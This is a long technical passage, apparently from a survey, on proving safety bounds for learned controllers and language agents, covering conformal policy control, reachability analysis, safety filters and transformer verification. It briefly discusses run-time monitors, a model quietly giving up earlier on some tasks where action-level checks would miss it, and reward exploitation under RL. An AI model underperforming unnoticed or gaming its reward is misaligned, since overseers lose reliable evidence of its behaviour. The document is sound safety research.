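At deployment, the system uses *rejection sampling*. The optimized policy proposes an action, and the system accepts it with a probability equal to the action's capped value divided by its original value. In the example, the system always accepts A and B but accepts C one time in six. It accepts half of all proposals, so it needs two proposals per action on average. If β is small, proposing actions from the safe policy can be more efficient. Neither approach requires retraining, so an engineer can change α and reuse both policies.

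The theorem doesn't quite guarantee an average loss of α. The limit is

α + max(α, B − α)·s

where B is the largest possible loss and s is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. With α = 5%, B = 1 and s = 0.02, the limit is 6.9%. The theorem also assumes exact weights, which are too expensive to compute after several rounds of improvement. In practice, Prinster and colleagues treat all past policies as one mixture and estimate the largest weight from samples, so the guarantee for the deployed system is only approximate.

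### What the experiments tested

The main text of *Conformal Policy Control* reports three experiments, but only two test policy control. In the other, the researchers removed claims from a language model's answers to medical questions if the claims' confidence scores were below a threshold. The loss was the share of remaining claims that were false. The method kept this share at or below the target at all 20 levels tested, from 0.5% to 10%, and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives. This supports the theorem about choosing a threshold when raising it can either increase or decrease the loss. The experiment doesn't test the likelihood-ratio limit, because no policy changed.

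The second experiment used policy control to choose training data for models of robot-arm movement, aircraft-wing noise and medical care use. The learner started with 48 records and added ten more, one at a time. Its optimized policy favored records with uncertain predictions, but these were also more likely to break an artificial feasibility rule. With α set to 20%, the method kept violations at that target while the model's prediction error fell. In some cases, the error was lower than without control.

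In the third experiment, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols in a simplified version of protein design. Without control, over 80% of its proposals were soon infeasible. Policy control kept the infeasible share near the chosen limit. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no control, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

A test in the appendix applied policy control to an existing optimization method with α = 40%. Violations stayed well below 40% at all three settings tested, while the same method without policy control exceeded 40%.

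These results show that the method can work with several kinds of policy, but the tolerances are very loose for safety. Much lower tolerances require far more data, because the imaginary record alone can exceed the limit. For α = 0.1%, even a policy identical to the safe one needs 999 calibration records without a violation. A policy whose largest weight is 20 and average weight is 1 needs about 20,000.

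### What the guarantees leave out

Conformal policy control limits the *average* risk over new situations and over possible sets of calibration data. An average of 5% could mean a risk of 1% after nine calibrations out of ten and 41% after the tenth. The engineer calibrates once and can't tell which case applies. Prinster and colleagues contrast this with *Seldonian algorithms*, which return a policy only if there is enough evidence that it meets the limit with, say, 95% probability. These protect better against an unlucky calibration, but they are more conservative and can't make an existing unsafe policy safe by restricting its actions.

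An average over situations can also hide a small group of situations where the policy nearly always fails. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) addresses a related problem in deciding whom to treat. A treatment that helps 60% of people and harms 40% by the same amount improves the average outcome, but may be unacceptable. The method limits the probability that a new person receives the treatment and does worse than they would have without it. This resembles comparing two policies under the same disturbance, except that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the method uses indirect evidence. The guarantee is still an average over people, and it assumes that new people come from the same population as the data. Treating a random 5% of people would keep the harm rate below 5%, so meeting the limit doesn't show that a policy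 is useful.

The likelihood-ratio argument assumes that actions have the same effects as before and that situations arise as often as before. Prinster and colleagues note that if those frequencies change, the engineer may have to recalibrate or accept a higher risk. In a closed loop, the learned policy's own actions can cause this change. An engineer can treat an entire run as one action, but the ratios for each step are then multiplied together.

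The calibration data must also come from a policy that sometimes takes the actions in question. The four-state reactor's MPC always chooses the same action in a given state, so every other action has probability zero and the cap removes it. Conformal policy control would then return the MPC itself. For such a reference, a worst-case ε or a test over whole runs is more useful.

None of these statistical guarantees covers an adversary who picks the input. Katz and colleagues point out that simulations can't guarantee safe behavior in every scenario, and Bak and Tran's backward search found a collision at a much higher speed than any in their random encounters.

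A cap on the likelihood ratio offers some protection against an adversary who chooses the input, because the inequality holds separately for every input. If the cap is 20, the learned policy's expected loss on any input is at most 20 times the reference's loss on that input. However, the reference's loss on the chosen input may be much higher than its average. If the reference violates a rule 0.1% of the time overall but 5% of the time on the chosen input, a cap of 20 allows the learned policy to violate it every time on that input.

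## Agents with camera input or many degrees of freedom

Many methods for proving safety store a value at every point of a grid over the system's states. With 100 points per dimension and four bytes per point, the grid takes up 4 megabytes for three state variables, 4 terabytes for six and 4 trillion terabytes for twelve. The forward reachability tools described earlier avoid such grids by following one set of starting states, but the largest systems in their annual competition have only 12 state variables. Cameras cause a separate problem, because no equation gives the image a camera will record in each state.

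### The value function and the backward reachable tube

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* works backward from a set of failure states to find the states from which the controller cannot guarantee avoiding failure. An engineer first chooses a function l(x), such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, that is positive in acceptable states and zero or negative in the failure set. The *value function* V is the lowest l that the system will reach from a given state if the controller acts as well as possible and the disturbance is as bad as possible. If V is positive, the controller can avoid failure throughout the time horizon. The states where V is zero or negative form the *backward reachable tube*.

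With no steps remaining, V equals l. Each additional step follows from the one before:

V(x, k+1) = min{ l(x), max over u of min over w of V(f(x, u, w), k) }

where k is the number of steps remaining, u the action and w the disturbance. For example, take the earlier system x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k), where the action can't exceed 0.15 and the state must stay within 1 of zero, so l(x) = 1 − |x|. At x = 0.9, l is 0.1, but even with the strongest correction the state reaches 0.966 after two steps and 1.009 after three. V is therefore 0.034 with two steps remaining and −0.009 with three. As the horizon grows, the tube expands to cover everything outside the recoverable set, which extends to 0.75 on either side of zero.

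In continuous time, the recursion becomes a differential equation in the time remaining, τ:

∂V/∂τ = min{ 0, max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w) }

V can only fall as τ increases, because the system has more time in which to fail.

### Checking a particular policy on a grid

This tube assumes the best possible controller, so a state outside it may still be unsafe under a particular learned policy. To verify that policy, we replace the maximum over actions with the policy's own action. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) does this for controllers that receive an inaccurate estimate of the state, and treats the estimation error as a second disturbance. If the controller is a neural network, a verifier bounds the actions the network could take at each grid point, and the calculation uses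 the worst action within those bounds.

Their largest system is a simulated rover with three state variables, two for position and one for heading. With time as a fourth dimension, the grid has 100 million points. The rover drives in the dark, and its position estimate can drift by another 0.1 meters per second in each direction until it turns on its headlights. Bounding the network's actions took about 30 minutes on a graphics processor, and computing the value function took 20 seconds.

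The network imitates an MPC, and Lin and colleagues computed tubes for both. The network's tube was consistently larger, and the difference shows where the guarantee is lost when the network replaces the MPC. Part of this difference comes from loose bounds on the network, since they could calculate the worst action exactly only for the MPC. Random simulation of the MPC, with 10,000 runs from each grid state, missed many of the unsafe states.

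In a simpler test with one obstacle, running the motion in reverse with the forward reachability tool NNV produced tubes with 1.9 to 3.2 times the volume of those computed on a grid. The ratio grew with the horizon, as expected from the wrapping effect. A grid therefore seems the better choice for systems with up to about four states. But a grid solution is still a numerical approximation, and it's hard to know in advance how fine the grid has to be.

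### Replacing the grid with a network

*DeepReach* (2020) introduced a neural network that estimates V from a state and the time remaining. Each training step draws tens of thousands of random states and times, differentiates the network's output at each one, and substitutes the result into the differential equation. Training reduces the *residual*, the difference between the equation's two sides. Training starts near τ = 0, where V must equal l, and gradually extends the horizon. Storage depends on the size of the network instead of growing exponentially with the number of state variables.

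The result depends heavily on which points the method samples. *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Park and Tu, 2026) describes successors to DeepReach that use model predictive control (MPC) to generate approximate values for training. The paper's simpler method samples points along simulated trajectories, using the best actions and worst disturbances according to the current network. It often matched the MPC-guided method on safety and had a lower average error.

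Reinforcement learning can estimate V from observed transitions when the equations of motion are unknown. It usually uses a discounted recursion:

V(x) = (1 − γ)·l(x) + γ·min{ l(x), max over u of V(x⁺) }

Here x⁺ is the next state and γ is a discount slightly below 1. Without this discount, any constant below the lowest value of l would also satisfy the recursion, and a filter using that constant would classify every state as bound to fail. This version leaves out the worst-case disturbance.

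Both methods produce an estimate instead of a proof, because a small error at the sampled points doesn't limit the error elsewhere. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains which errors are dangerous. If the learned V falls too slowly as the time remaining increases, it ends up too high, and the network may classify an unsafe state as safe. DeepReach penalizes errors in both directions equally, whereas ConDR trains V to fall slightly faster than the equation requires. ConDR also adds a term to the training loss so that the network doesn't classify every state as unsafe.

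Givens and colleagues used the learned value functions as safety filters on four simulated systems. The table shows how often the systems collided.

| System | States | No filter | DeepReach | ConDR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two aircraft, relative coordinates | 3 | 26.5% | 8.3% | 4.7% |
| Two aircraft, absolute coordinates | 6 | 18.2% | 11.8% | 9.6% |
| Three vehicles | 9 | 15.5% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
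| Quadrotor | 13 | 8.5% | 8.1% | 5.2% |

Some of these collisions may have been unavoidable, because nobody had checked that the starting states were recoverable. When the three-state system started only from states known to be safe and the other aircraft flew straight at it, DeepReach had collisions in 4.6% of runs and ConDR had none.

If the residual is at most δ everywhere, then the states where the learned V is at most δ times the horizon are guaranteed to contain the true tube. For ConDR, Givens and colleagues estimated δ from 200,000 random points, which supports a claim with 99.9% confidence that the limit holds in 99% of the region. But the theorem requires the limit to hold throughout the region, and a serious error could lie in the remaining 1%.

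### Turning the estimate back into a proof

*Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues, 2025) closes this gap with a solver that searches the whole region for a point where the residual is too large. If the solver finds one, the network trains on more points nearby. If it proves none exist, the error in V has a guaranteed limit everywhere in the region.

Solanki and colleagues demonstrated this on a system with only two states, position and velocity, using a network with 16 neurons. The solver took 1,367 seconds to prove an error limit of 0.30 and 5,537 seconds to prove the best limit, 0.243. An error of 0.243 is still large, because the function defining the starting set has a minimum of only −0.5. They note that the solver limits the size of the network in practice. *Verifiable Error Bounds for Physics-Informed Neural Network Solutions* (2026) certifies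 networks with 400 hidden neurons for two related equations, but says that certification in higher dimensions is still challenging.

A safety proof needs only a failure-free set that is invariant under a backup policy. The set doesn't have to be the largest possible, and V doesn't have to be accurate. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to represent such a set and uses a mixed-integer program to check that the set is failure-free and invariant. A filter then allows an action only if the next state is in the set, and otherwise uses the backup policy. The filter prevented all violations in tests on a small autonomous race car.

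The proof applies to a second network that approximates how the car moves under the backup policy. Clement and colleagues' theorem assumes this approximation is exact throughout the set. To apply the theorem to the real car, an engineer would have to bound the approximation error and show that the guarantee still holds on the set despite that error.

### Controllers with camera input

A camera can record many different images from the same position, depending on the weather, the light and what else is in view. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that this makes it hard even to state what needs to be proved. For example, a claim about "all images with a car five meters ahead" has no precise mathematical meaning.

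*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) trains an image generator to stand in for the camera. The generator produces an image from the system's state and a few extra variables that represent the surroundings. Connecting it to the controller gives a single network that turns the state and these variables into an action. This network has only a few inputs, so reachability tools can analyze it.

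In the first case study, an aircraft taxis at 5 meters per second. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centerline and its heading error from each image, and a simple rule sets the steering angle. The earlier method bounded the steering angle, then calculated the aircraft's motion separately and rounded the result outward to whole grid cells at every step. Cai and colleagues keep track of how the steering angle depends on the aircraft's position and heading, and calculate two steps before rounding. They prove that an aircraft starting within 10 meters and 10 degrees of the centerline settles into a region of 240 cells near the center. The earlier method could only narrow the region to 661 cells.

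The second case is the emergency braking system that CLIPPER later analyzed. In simulations, 3,463 of the 10,000 combinations of distance and speed led to collisions. Calculating one step at a time proved none of the others safe, while calculating three steps together proved 2,669 safe. This left 38.7% of all combinations undecided, and CLIPPER started from these. Reducing the control frequency from 20 to 5 updates per second cut the undecided share to 3.5%, because the tool had to round less often.

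These guarantees cover only the images that the generator can produce. If it never produces a wet runway at dusk, the proof doesn't apply to one. The 2021 paper therefore proposes a measure of how well the generator covers plausible images, but this is an estimate from data. The guarantees are also limited to the permitted range of the extra variables. In the braking study, these variables stay within 0.01 of zero, so the proof may cover very little variation in appearance. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) still requires grayscale images of fairly low resolution.

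Another option is to skip the images and bound the error in the state estimate. Lin and colleagues did this for a similar taxiing controller, using errors measured on simulated runway images. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if every error is within limits that cover 99.68% of the measured errors. The error would exceed these limits on about one image in 300. If the errors were independent and the controller used one image per second, about 6% of 20-second runs would include at least one such image. The proof wouldn't cover those runs, although a single large error might do no harm.

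Error limits of this kind also bound the action deviation. In the study by Cai and colleagues, the steering angle is −0.74 times the estimated distance from the centerline minus 0.44 times the estimated heading error. If the reference policy applies the same rule to the true state, and the estimates are off by at most 0.5 meters and 2 degrees, then ε is 0.74 × 0.5 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.25 degrees.

### Safety filters based on a learned world model

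An engineer may have neither equations of motion nor a short list of states for a robot arm that handles household objects. A *world model* is a network trained on recorded data to predict the results of actions. It compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state for a proposed action. A *latent safety filter* learns l from examples labeled as safe or failed, and uses reinforcement learning to estimate V from the world model's predictions. If V falls to a threshold, a learned safety policy takes over.

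In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) show how errors in the world model can make such a filter overconfident. They trained one on a simulated car, then added a slippery area where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Existing filters reacted too late and the car hit an obstacle. One of them measures uncertainty by how much several networks' predictions disagree, but here the networks made the same wrong prediction.

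Their filter compares each predicted latent state with the one inferred from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the latent state with the lowest V and bases its decision on that value. When the world model is accurate, the radius is small and the filter rarely intervenes.

Cao and Bansal tested four filters, including their own, on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. They replayed recorded successes and failures with each filter under three conditions, for a total of 480 runs. When the camera images were ten steps out of date, their filter prevented at least twice as many failures as any other. In a simulated task, the same type of arm had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. The filter based on disagreement had the fewest failures in this task when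 the world model was wrong, but it often left the task unfinished.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, which does not limit how often the robot fails. With their hardware settings, the theorem gives at least a 75% chance that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 62% of steps over a 100-step run. The theorem assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, which may not be true once the filter changes the robot's actions. They state that the method provides no formal safety guarantee.

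Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, trained a single filter that accepts instructions such as "avoid the milk box". An existing robot-control model encodes the camera images, the robot's pose and the instruction together, and the filter estimates V from this encoding. They tested it in simulation on 50 scenes per task.

In a pick-and-place task, the unfiltered policy hit a forbidden object in 76% of scenes but always finished the task. The camera-based filter reduced collisions to 46% of scenes and task success to 40%. A version that received the exact positions of all objects also had collisions in 46% of scenes, so poor vision can't be the main cause of the remaining collisions. In a wiping task, the camera-based filter only reduced collisions from 84% to 72%, while the version with exact positions reduced them to 48%.

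The filter's behavior depended on the instruction. In pick-and-place scenes with two objects, the unfiltered policy steered toward each object in turn, and the robot touched the forbidden one 26% of the time and the permitted one 74% of the time. The collision rate rose to 52% with objects that weren't in the filter's training data.

Tabbara and colleagues also tested whether vision-language models could supply l by judging whether an image shows a failure. The best of eleven models detected only 56.4% of failures, and several labeled almost every image as safe. Newer models may do better, but a filter trained on labels like these would miss many of the failures it is supposed to prevent.

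### Distance from failure and distance from the reference

Except for the error limits in the taxiing example, these methods bound or estimate how close the system comes to failure, not how far it departs from a reference policy. Two policies that pass an obstacle on opposite sides can both have a high V. However, a value function computed for the reference's closed loop shows, for each starting state, how much deviation that loop can tolerate.

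Let V_ref be this function, and let G be the most it can change per unit change in the state. If the learned policy's action is within ε of the reference's, the next state is off by at most L·ε, so each step reduces the guaranteed clearance by at most G·L·ε. The learned policy therefore avoids failure for N steps if

V_ref(x, N) > N·G·L·ε

In the first tube example, the reference halves the state at each step, L is 1 and ε is 0.05. If the state must stay within 1 of zero, V_ref is 0.5 at x = 0.5 and G is 1, so the value-function guarantee lasts nine steps. The tube formula gives a radius of 0.1 that holds for unlimited time, because it accounts for the shrinking of earlier errors. The value function is more useful when no contraction rate is available, although G can be very large if the closed loop amplifies small differences.

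An engineer could also treat excessive deviation as the failure. In the earlier paired system, with reference state x and gap e, setting l = r − ‖e‖ makes every gap of r or more a failure. The backward reachable tube then contains every starting state from which the two policies can drift that far apart. But pairing doubles the number of state variables, so a system with three would need a grid of 10¹² cells. A DeepReach-style network could handle more variables, but its result would again be an estimate unless a separate check proved it.

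## Obstacles to proving such bounds for language agents

A language agent is a large language model that carries out tasks by writing text, some of which a computer runs as commands. The model reads everything so far, including its instructions, its own earlier text and the results of its commands, then writes the next *token* (a word or part of a word) and repeats. This is a closed loop, so a tube argument applies in principle, but almost every part of the argument is missing in practice.

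| Part of the argument | Four-state reactor | Language agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | An MPC with a stability proof | Usually an earlier model that people have tested |
| State | Four concentrations | The whole context, plus files, websites and people |
| Distance between actions | Difference in feed concentration | None that tracks consequences |
| Effect of a changed action | At most 0.05 times the change | Unknown |
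| Recovery from errors | Covered by the MPC's robustness proof | Unknown |
| Outside disturbance | Up to 0.001 | Anything a website or person might send |

### A state that grows with every token

Nearly all large language models are *transformers*, which store two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, for every token in every layer. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, note that this key-value cache can serve as an exact state for the model. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, each token adds 18,432 numbers to the cache. A context of 1,000 tokens therefore has a state of about 18 million numbers, while the largest systems in the closed-loop verification competition have states of 12 numbers.

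This growth also rules out the usual argument for a bound that holds for unlimited time, which needs an invariant set. The cache gets longer at every step, so no set of caches of a fixed length can be invariant. An engineer could cap the context and discard the oldest tokens, but the proof would then have to cover every context up to the cap. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows around 10⁴⁷ contexts of just ten tokens.

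Karnik and Bansal consider the full cache impractical for safety analysis, so they replace it with the model's internal representation of the last token at one layer, which has a fixed size. But two contexts could have nearly the same representation and still continue differently, so a proof about this reduced state wouldn't automatically apply to the model. They use the reduced state to learn an estimated value function, like those in the previous section.

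Part of the state is also outside the model. If an agent deletes a file, later commands may fail even if the context contains no record of the deletion.

### No useful distance between actions

The number of characters or words changed in a command or instruction doesn't limit how much its consequences change. For example, `rm -rf /tmp/build` deletes one folder of temporary files, but adding a space before `/build` makes it delete the entire temporary folder. Adding "not" to an instruction reverses it. Conversely, two programs with hardly a line in common may do exactly the same thing.

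We could instead call two commands close if they leave the environment in nearly the same state. When a command affects only an isolated test computer, an engineer can copy that computer, run both commands and compare the results. But this comparison covers only one starting state, and a tube needs a limit that holds in every state the agent might reach. The engineer also can't copy a website that someone else runs, or a person who reads the agent's email.

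Comparing the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token is much easier. But as with VerticalCAS's scores, a tiny difference in probabilities can change which token the model picks.

### Errors that stay in the context

A reactor's closed loop can pull the state back after an error, but if a language agent writes down a wrong assumption, it stays in the context, where the model can read it at every later step. Agents often correct their mistakes, for example when a test fails, but there is no known contraction rate for these corrections. Without one, the error recursion gives no bound that holds however long the agent runs.

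Language models also usually sample tokens from the probabilities they compute, so two runs of the same model can differ. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) points out that two runs of the same safety evaluation can lead to different conclusions. Giving two language models the same random numbers works like giving two controllers the same disturbance, but only until the models pick different tokens, because after that they are reading different contexts.

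Suppose two models are so similar that, in any context, they pick different tokens only 0.1% of the time when they share random numbers. The guaranteed chance that they write identical text is then:

| Length of text | Guaranteed chance of identical text |
|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 90% |
| 1,000 tokens | 37% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% |

This is the favorable case from Simchowitz and colleagues, in which a policy chooses from a finite list. The guarantee still becomes useless within a few thousand tokens, and an agent working on a long task can write far more than that. Most differences in wording are probably harmless, but proving this would again require a distance that reflects their consequences.

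Always picking the most probable token, as Karnik and Bansal assume, removes the randomness, but the output then changes abruptly whenever the two most probable tokens swap ranks.

Some deviations don't show up in any single action. Suppose a reference model completes 80% of both coding and research tasks. A new model still completes 80% of the coding tasks but only 70% of the research tasks, because it gives up on them slightly earlier. Each failure looks like one the reference might also have had, so a run-time check on individual actions would probably miss the change. A standard statistical test needs about 300 tasks of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

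### What attention does to linear bounds

Even without these problems, an engineer would have to bound the output of the transformer itself. In a ReLU network, only the ReLUs need approximating, because each layer multiplies its inputs by fixed weights. Attention, the part of a transformer that relates tokens to each other, multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, so these products need approximating too.

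For each token, an *attention head* computes a list of numbers called a *query*. It multiplies the query entry by entry with the key of each token it can attend to, and adds up the products to get that token's score. Softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values.

Suppose one entry of a query, q, and the matching entry of a key, k, can each be anywhere from −1 to 1. Two linear upper limits on their product are

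qk ≤ q − k + 1 and qk ≤ k − q + 1

At q = 1 and k = −1, the product is −1. The limit k − q + 1 gives exactly −1, but q − k + 1 gives 3. At q = −1 and k = 1, the two results are swapped. At q = k = 0, both limits give 1, although the product is 0. In GPT-2 small, each score is the sum of 64 such products, so the errors add up.

Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two limits. For each product, an optimizer chooses a number α between 0 and 1 and uses

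(1 − α)(q − k + 1) + α(k − q + 1)

The method they compared against always uses α = 0. Optimizing α let them certify input changes up to 3.6 times as large with six layers, but made little difference with one. Their models classify the sentiment of a sentence, and the input changes are limited to one word's vector. They say transformer verification is still at a very early stage, and Kaulen and colleagues call neural network verification in general an open problem.

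The softmax seems to be less of an obstacle than these products. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that finding a head's worst-case output is NP-hard when the query and a key can both vary within boxes, even with only two tokens. If the score between them can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no polynomial-time method can always estimate the worst case to within 0.5% of the output's range, unless P = NP. With a fixed query, the exact worst case for a head in GPT-2 small takes a fraction of a second to compute. But beyond the first layer, a query generally depends on every token up to its position, so it rarely stays fixed when the context changes.

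Ataei also measured how loose the bounds are on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. All the token vectors a head reads could change by up to 1% of their length. At the fifth token, the gap between CROWN's limit and the highest output found was a median of 2.2 times the range over which the output could move. Ataei's method, which bounds all the products in a head together, reduced the gap to about 0.1 times that range. But it took a median of 22 seconds per head, compared with at most 0.02 seconds for CROWN, and over six minutes at the thirteenth token.

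CROWN's bounds are loose partly because it bounds each operation separately. Layer normalization, for example, rescales a token's vector using the variance of its entries, of which there are 768 in GPT-2 small. If a change to the vector has length r, the squares of the changes to its entries add up to r². Bounding each entry separately allows every entry to change by r at once, which overestimates the change's own contribution to the variance by a factor of 767. Subtracting two networks' output ranges causes the same kind of error.

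Bounds also get looser as the context gets longer. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) derives the tightest possible bound on a weighted sum of softmax outputs when only the range of each score is known. In tests on synthetic attention problems, this bound certified 18% of cases with four tokens, 5% with eight, under 1% with 16 and none with 32 or more. Because no bound based only on score ranges can be tighter, further progress has to use the relationship between a token's score and its value, as Ataei's method does, or the relationships among the scores.

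### How sensitive a transformer can be

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. This is an obstacle to using a transformer's Lipschitz constant instead of bound propagation.

For example, suppose each token is a single number, the score between two tokens is their product, and the three tokens are 0, R and −R. The token at 0 gives all three equal weight, so its output is their average, 0. If we increase this token by a tiny amount δ, its attention shifts toward R, and its output rises by about (2R² + 1)/3 times δ. This is 67δ when R is 10 and 6,667δ when R is 100, so no single constant bounds the ratio of output change to input change for every R.

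In real transformers, normalization limits the size of attention's inputs, so attention's sensitivity to changes in them has an upper bound. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) proves that this bound grows at most in proportion to the square root of the number of tokens. In the paper's measurements of GPT-2 and BERT around real text, sensitivity grew with only about the fourth root. A context 100 times longer would therefore raise sensitivity about threefold on ordinary text, but up to tenfold on text chosen by an adversary.

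These figures are for one attention layer. The simplest bound on the whole network multiplies the layers' constants, and the result can be enormous. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* shows how much accuracy transformers lose when this bound is kept small.

In that 2025 paper, a transformer with 145 million parameters predicted 21% of tokens in internet text correctly when training kept its Lipschitz bound below 10. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% accuracy required letting the bound rise to 10²⁶⁴. The model's actual sensitivity to input changes is presumably far lower, but a proof can use only the bound.

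### The largest transformers certified so far

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked whether GPT-2 small keeps the same most likely next token when the vectors of all its input tokens change slightly. The original token stayed ahead of the other 19 leading candidates for 45 of 50 prompts, and ahead of the entire vocabulary for 20. To their knowledge, nobody had previously reported such a check on a model this large.

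The permitted changes are about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token, so they never turn one word into another, and the result doesn't cover a user who rephrases a request. Zhang and colleagues also estimate part of the approximation error from samples and double it for safety, so the result isn't strictly a proof. They found no counterexamples with their attacks.

Their method already struggles with GPT-2 medium, which is three times the size, at 355 million parameters. They tested whether attention heads in its second layer keep attending most to the same token. They certified this in 41% of cases, while attacks failed to change the token in 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

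Wadhwa and colleagues can handle models with 4 to 70 billion parameters because they don't analyze the network's internals. They fix one prompt and explore the possible responses, extending the most probable unfinished one first. A separate program checks each complete response. If the responses that pass have a total probability of 60% and those that fail have 25%, the true chance of passing is between 60% and 75%.

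The tests capped responses at 16 or 32 tokens, about enough for one or two commands. A prompt took roughly two minutes on the tasks with 32-token responses. For 143 of 300 coding prompts given to one model with 4 billion parameters, the bounds did not show whether the chance of passing was above or below 90%. Computation grows with response length, so this method can't yet cover a long task.

| Study | Transformer | What may vary | What the result covers |
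|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Up to 6 layers | One word's vector | The sentiment label |
| Ataei | One head of GPT-2 small at a time | The vectors of the tokens the head reads | The head's output in one direction |
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-2 small, 124 million parameters | All tokens' vectors, by less than a word swap | The most likely next token |
| Wadhwa and colleagues | 4 to 70 billion parameters | Nothing, since the prompt is fixed | The chance that a short response passes a check |

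None of these studies bounds the difference between two language models. The lockstep methods described earlier might extend to a lightly fine-tuned or compressed copy. If q and k are the original model's query and key, and q′ and k′ are the copy's, their scores differ by

q′·k′ − q·k = (q′ − q)·k′ + q·(k′ − k)

As in ReluDiff, both terms start small if the two models' weights are nearly the same. This looks like the most promising way to prove a value of ε for a language model. But the bound would probably hold only for small changes around particular prompts, and it would not limit the consequences of choosing a different token.

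### The dispute over formal guarantees for general agents

Some researchers think formal guarantees for advanced AI are feasible if they don't rest on an analysis of the network. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes combining three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification in the world model.

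The paper argues that AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical as the infrastructure that already has to meet strict standards, so developers should have to demonstrate safety above some level of risk or capability. It also argues that this approach could plausibly provide guarantees while keeping AI systems competitive.

Control envelopes already work this way for simple systems. In the cruise-control example, the equations of motion are the world model, avoiding a collision is the specification, and a proof shows which actions are safe. A verifier for a language agent could similarly check each program or plan the model proposes instead of bounding the transformer's outputs, so the looseness caused by attention would no longer matter.

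Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that a proof is about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats involve systems too complex to model in enough detail. The reactor's proof has the same limitation. But an engineer can measure the disturbances to a reactor, whereas the people a language agent deals with may change their behavior in response to it.

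One reply is that a world model can be an over-approximation that allows people to do anything, so it doesn't have to predict them. Suppose an agent buys parts for a company, and the payment system rejects any payment above $500. We can then prove that no single payment exceeds $500, whatever a supplier writes to the agent. We can't prove that the parts will arrive, because a world model that allows any behavior also allows the supplier to keep the money without sending them. We could prove it if we assumed that suppliers are honest, but the proof wouldn't apply to a dishonest supplier.

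Specifying what to prove is a separate obstacle. Wadhwa and colleagues note that harmfulness has no complete formal specification, and that no algorithm can decide in general whether code is secure. They therefore use substitutes, such as a classifier that scores a response's toxicity. A guarantee that every response scores below 0.5 would not rule out harmful responses that the classifier misses.

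The proposal therefore seems most convincing for tasks where the harm depends on a well-understood interface, such as a payment system, and much less convincing for an agent that can affect the world by persuading people. More capable AI could make world models and proofs easier to write, but someone would still have to check the world model against reality, and the evidence that it describes people and websites accurately would be statistical.

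## What can be bounded for language agents

Nobody can yet prove a useful ε for a large language model. Engineers can limit other quantities, such as how much more likely a response becomes or how much money an agent can spend, but only some of these limits come with a proof.

| Method | What it proves | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on divergence during training | A very loose limit, if training reaches its exact optimum | Whether training gets there |
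| Cap on the likelihood of whole outputs | No output is more than a fixed number of times as likely as under the reference | How safe the reference is |
| Learned monitor and steering | Nothing | Everything, so the evidence is test results |
| Search through likely responses | Limits on the chance that a short response to one prompt passes a check | Other prompts, longer responses and the check itself |
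| Restricted tool calls | The tools' modeled effects stay within set limits | Whether the model of the tools is right, and what the agent does by other means |

### What a penalty on average divergence permits

Developers often improve a language model by reinforcement learning, which makes responses that earn a high reward more likely. The reward is imperfect, so the model may learn to score well in ways nobody wanted. A common precaution is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model as it was before this training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard objective:

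average reward − λ · KL(π_learned ‖ π_ref)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty (most papers call it β). For a given prompt, the KL divergence is

KL(π_learned ‖ π_ref) = Σ π_learned(y) · ln( π_learned(y) / π_ref(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible responses y. This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over the learned model's responses, so a rare response adds little even if its ratio is enormous. Suppose the reference has a one in a million chance of deleting a user's files in response to some request, and the learned model has a 1% chance. If nothing else changes in relative terms, the divergence is

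0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99) ≈ 0.08 nats

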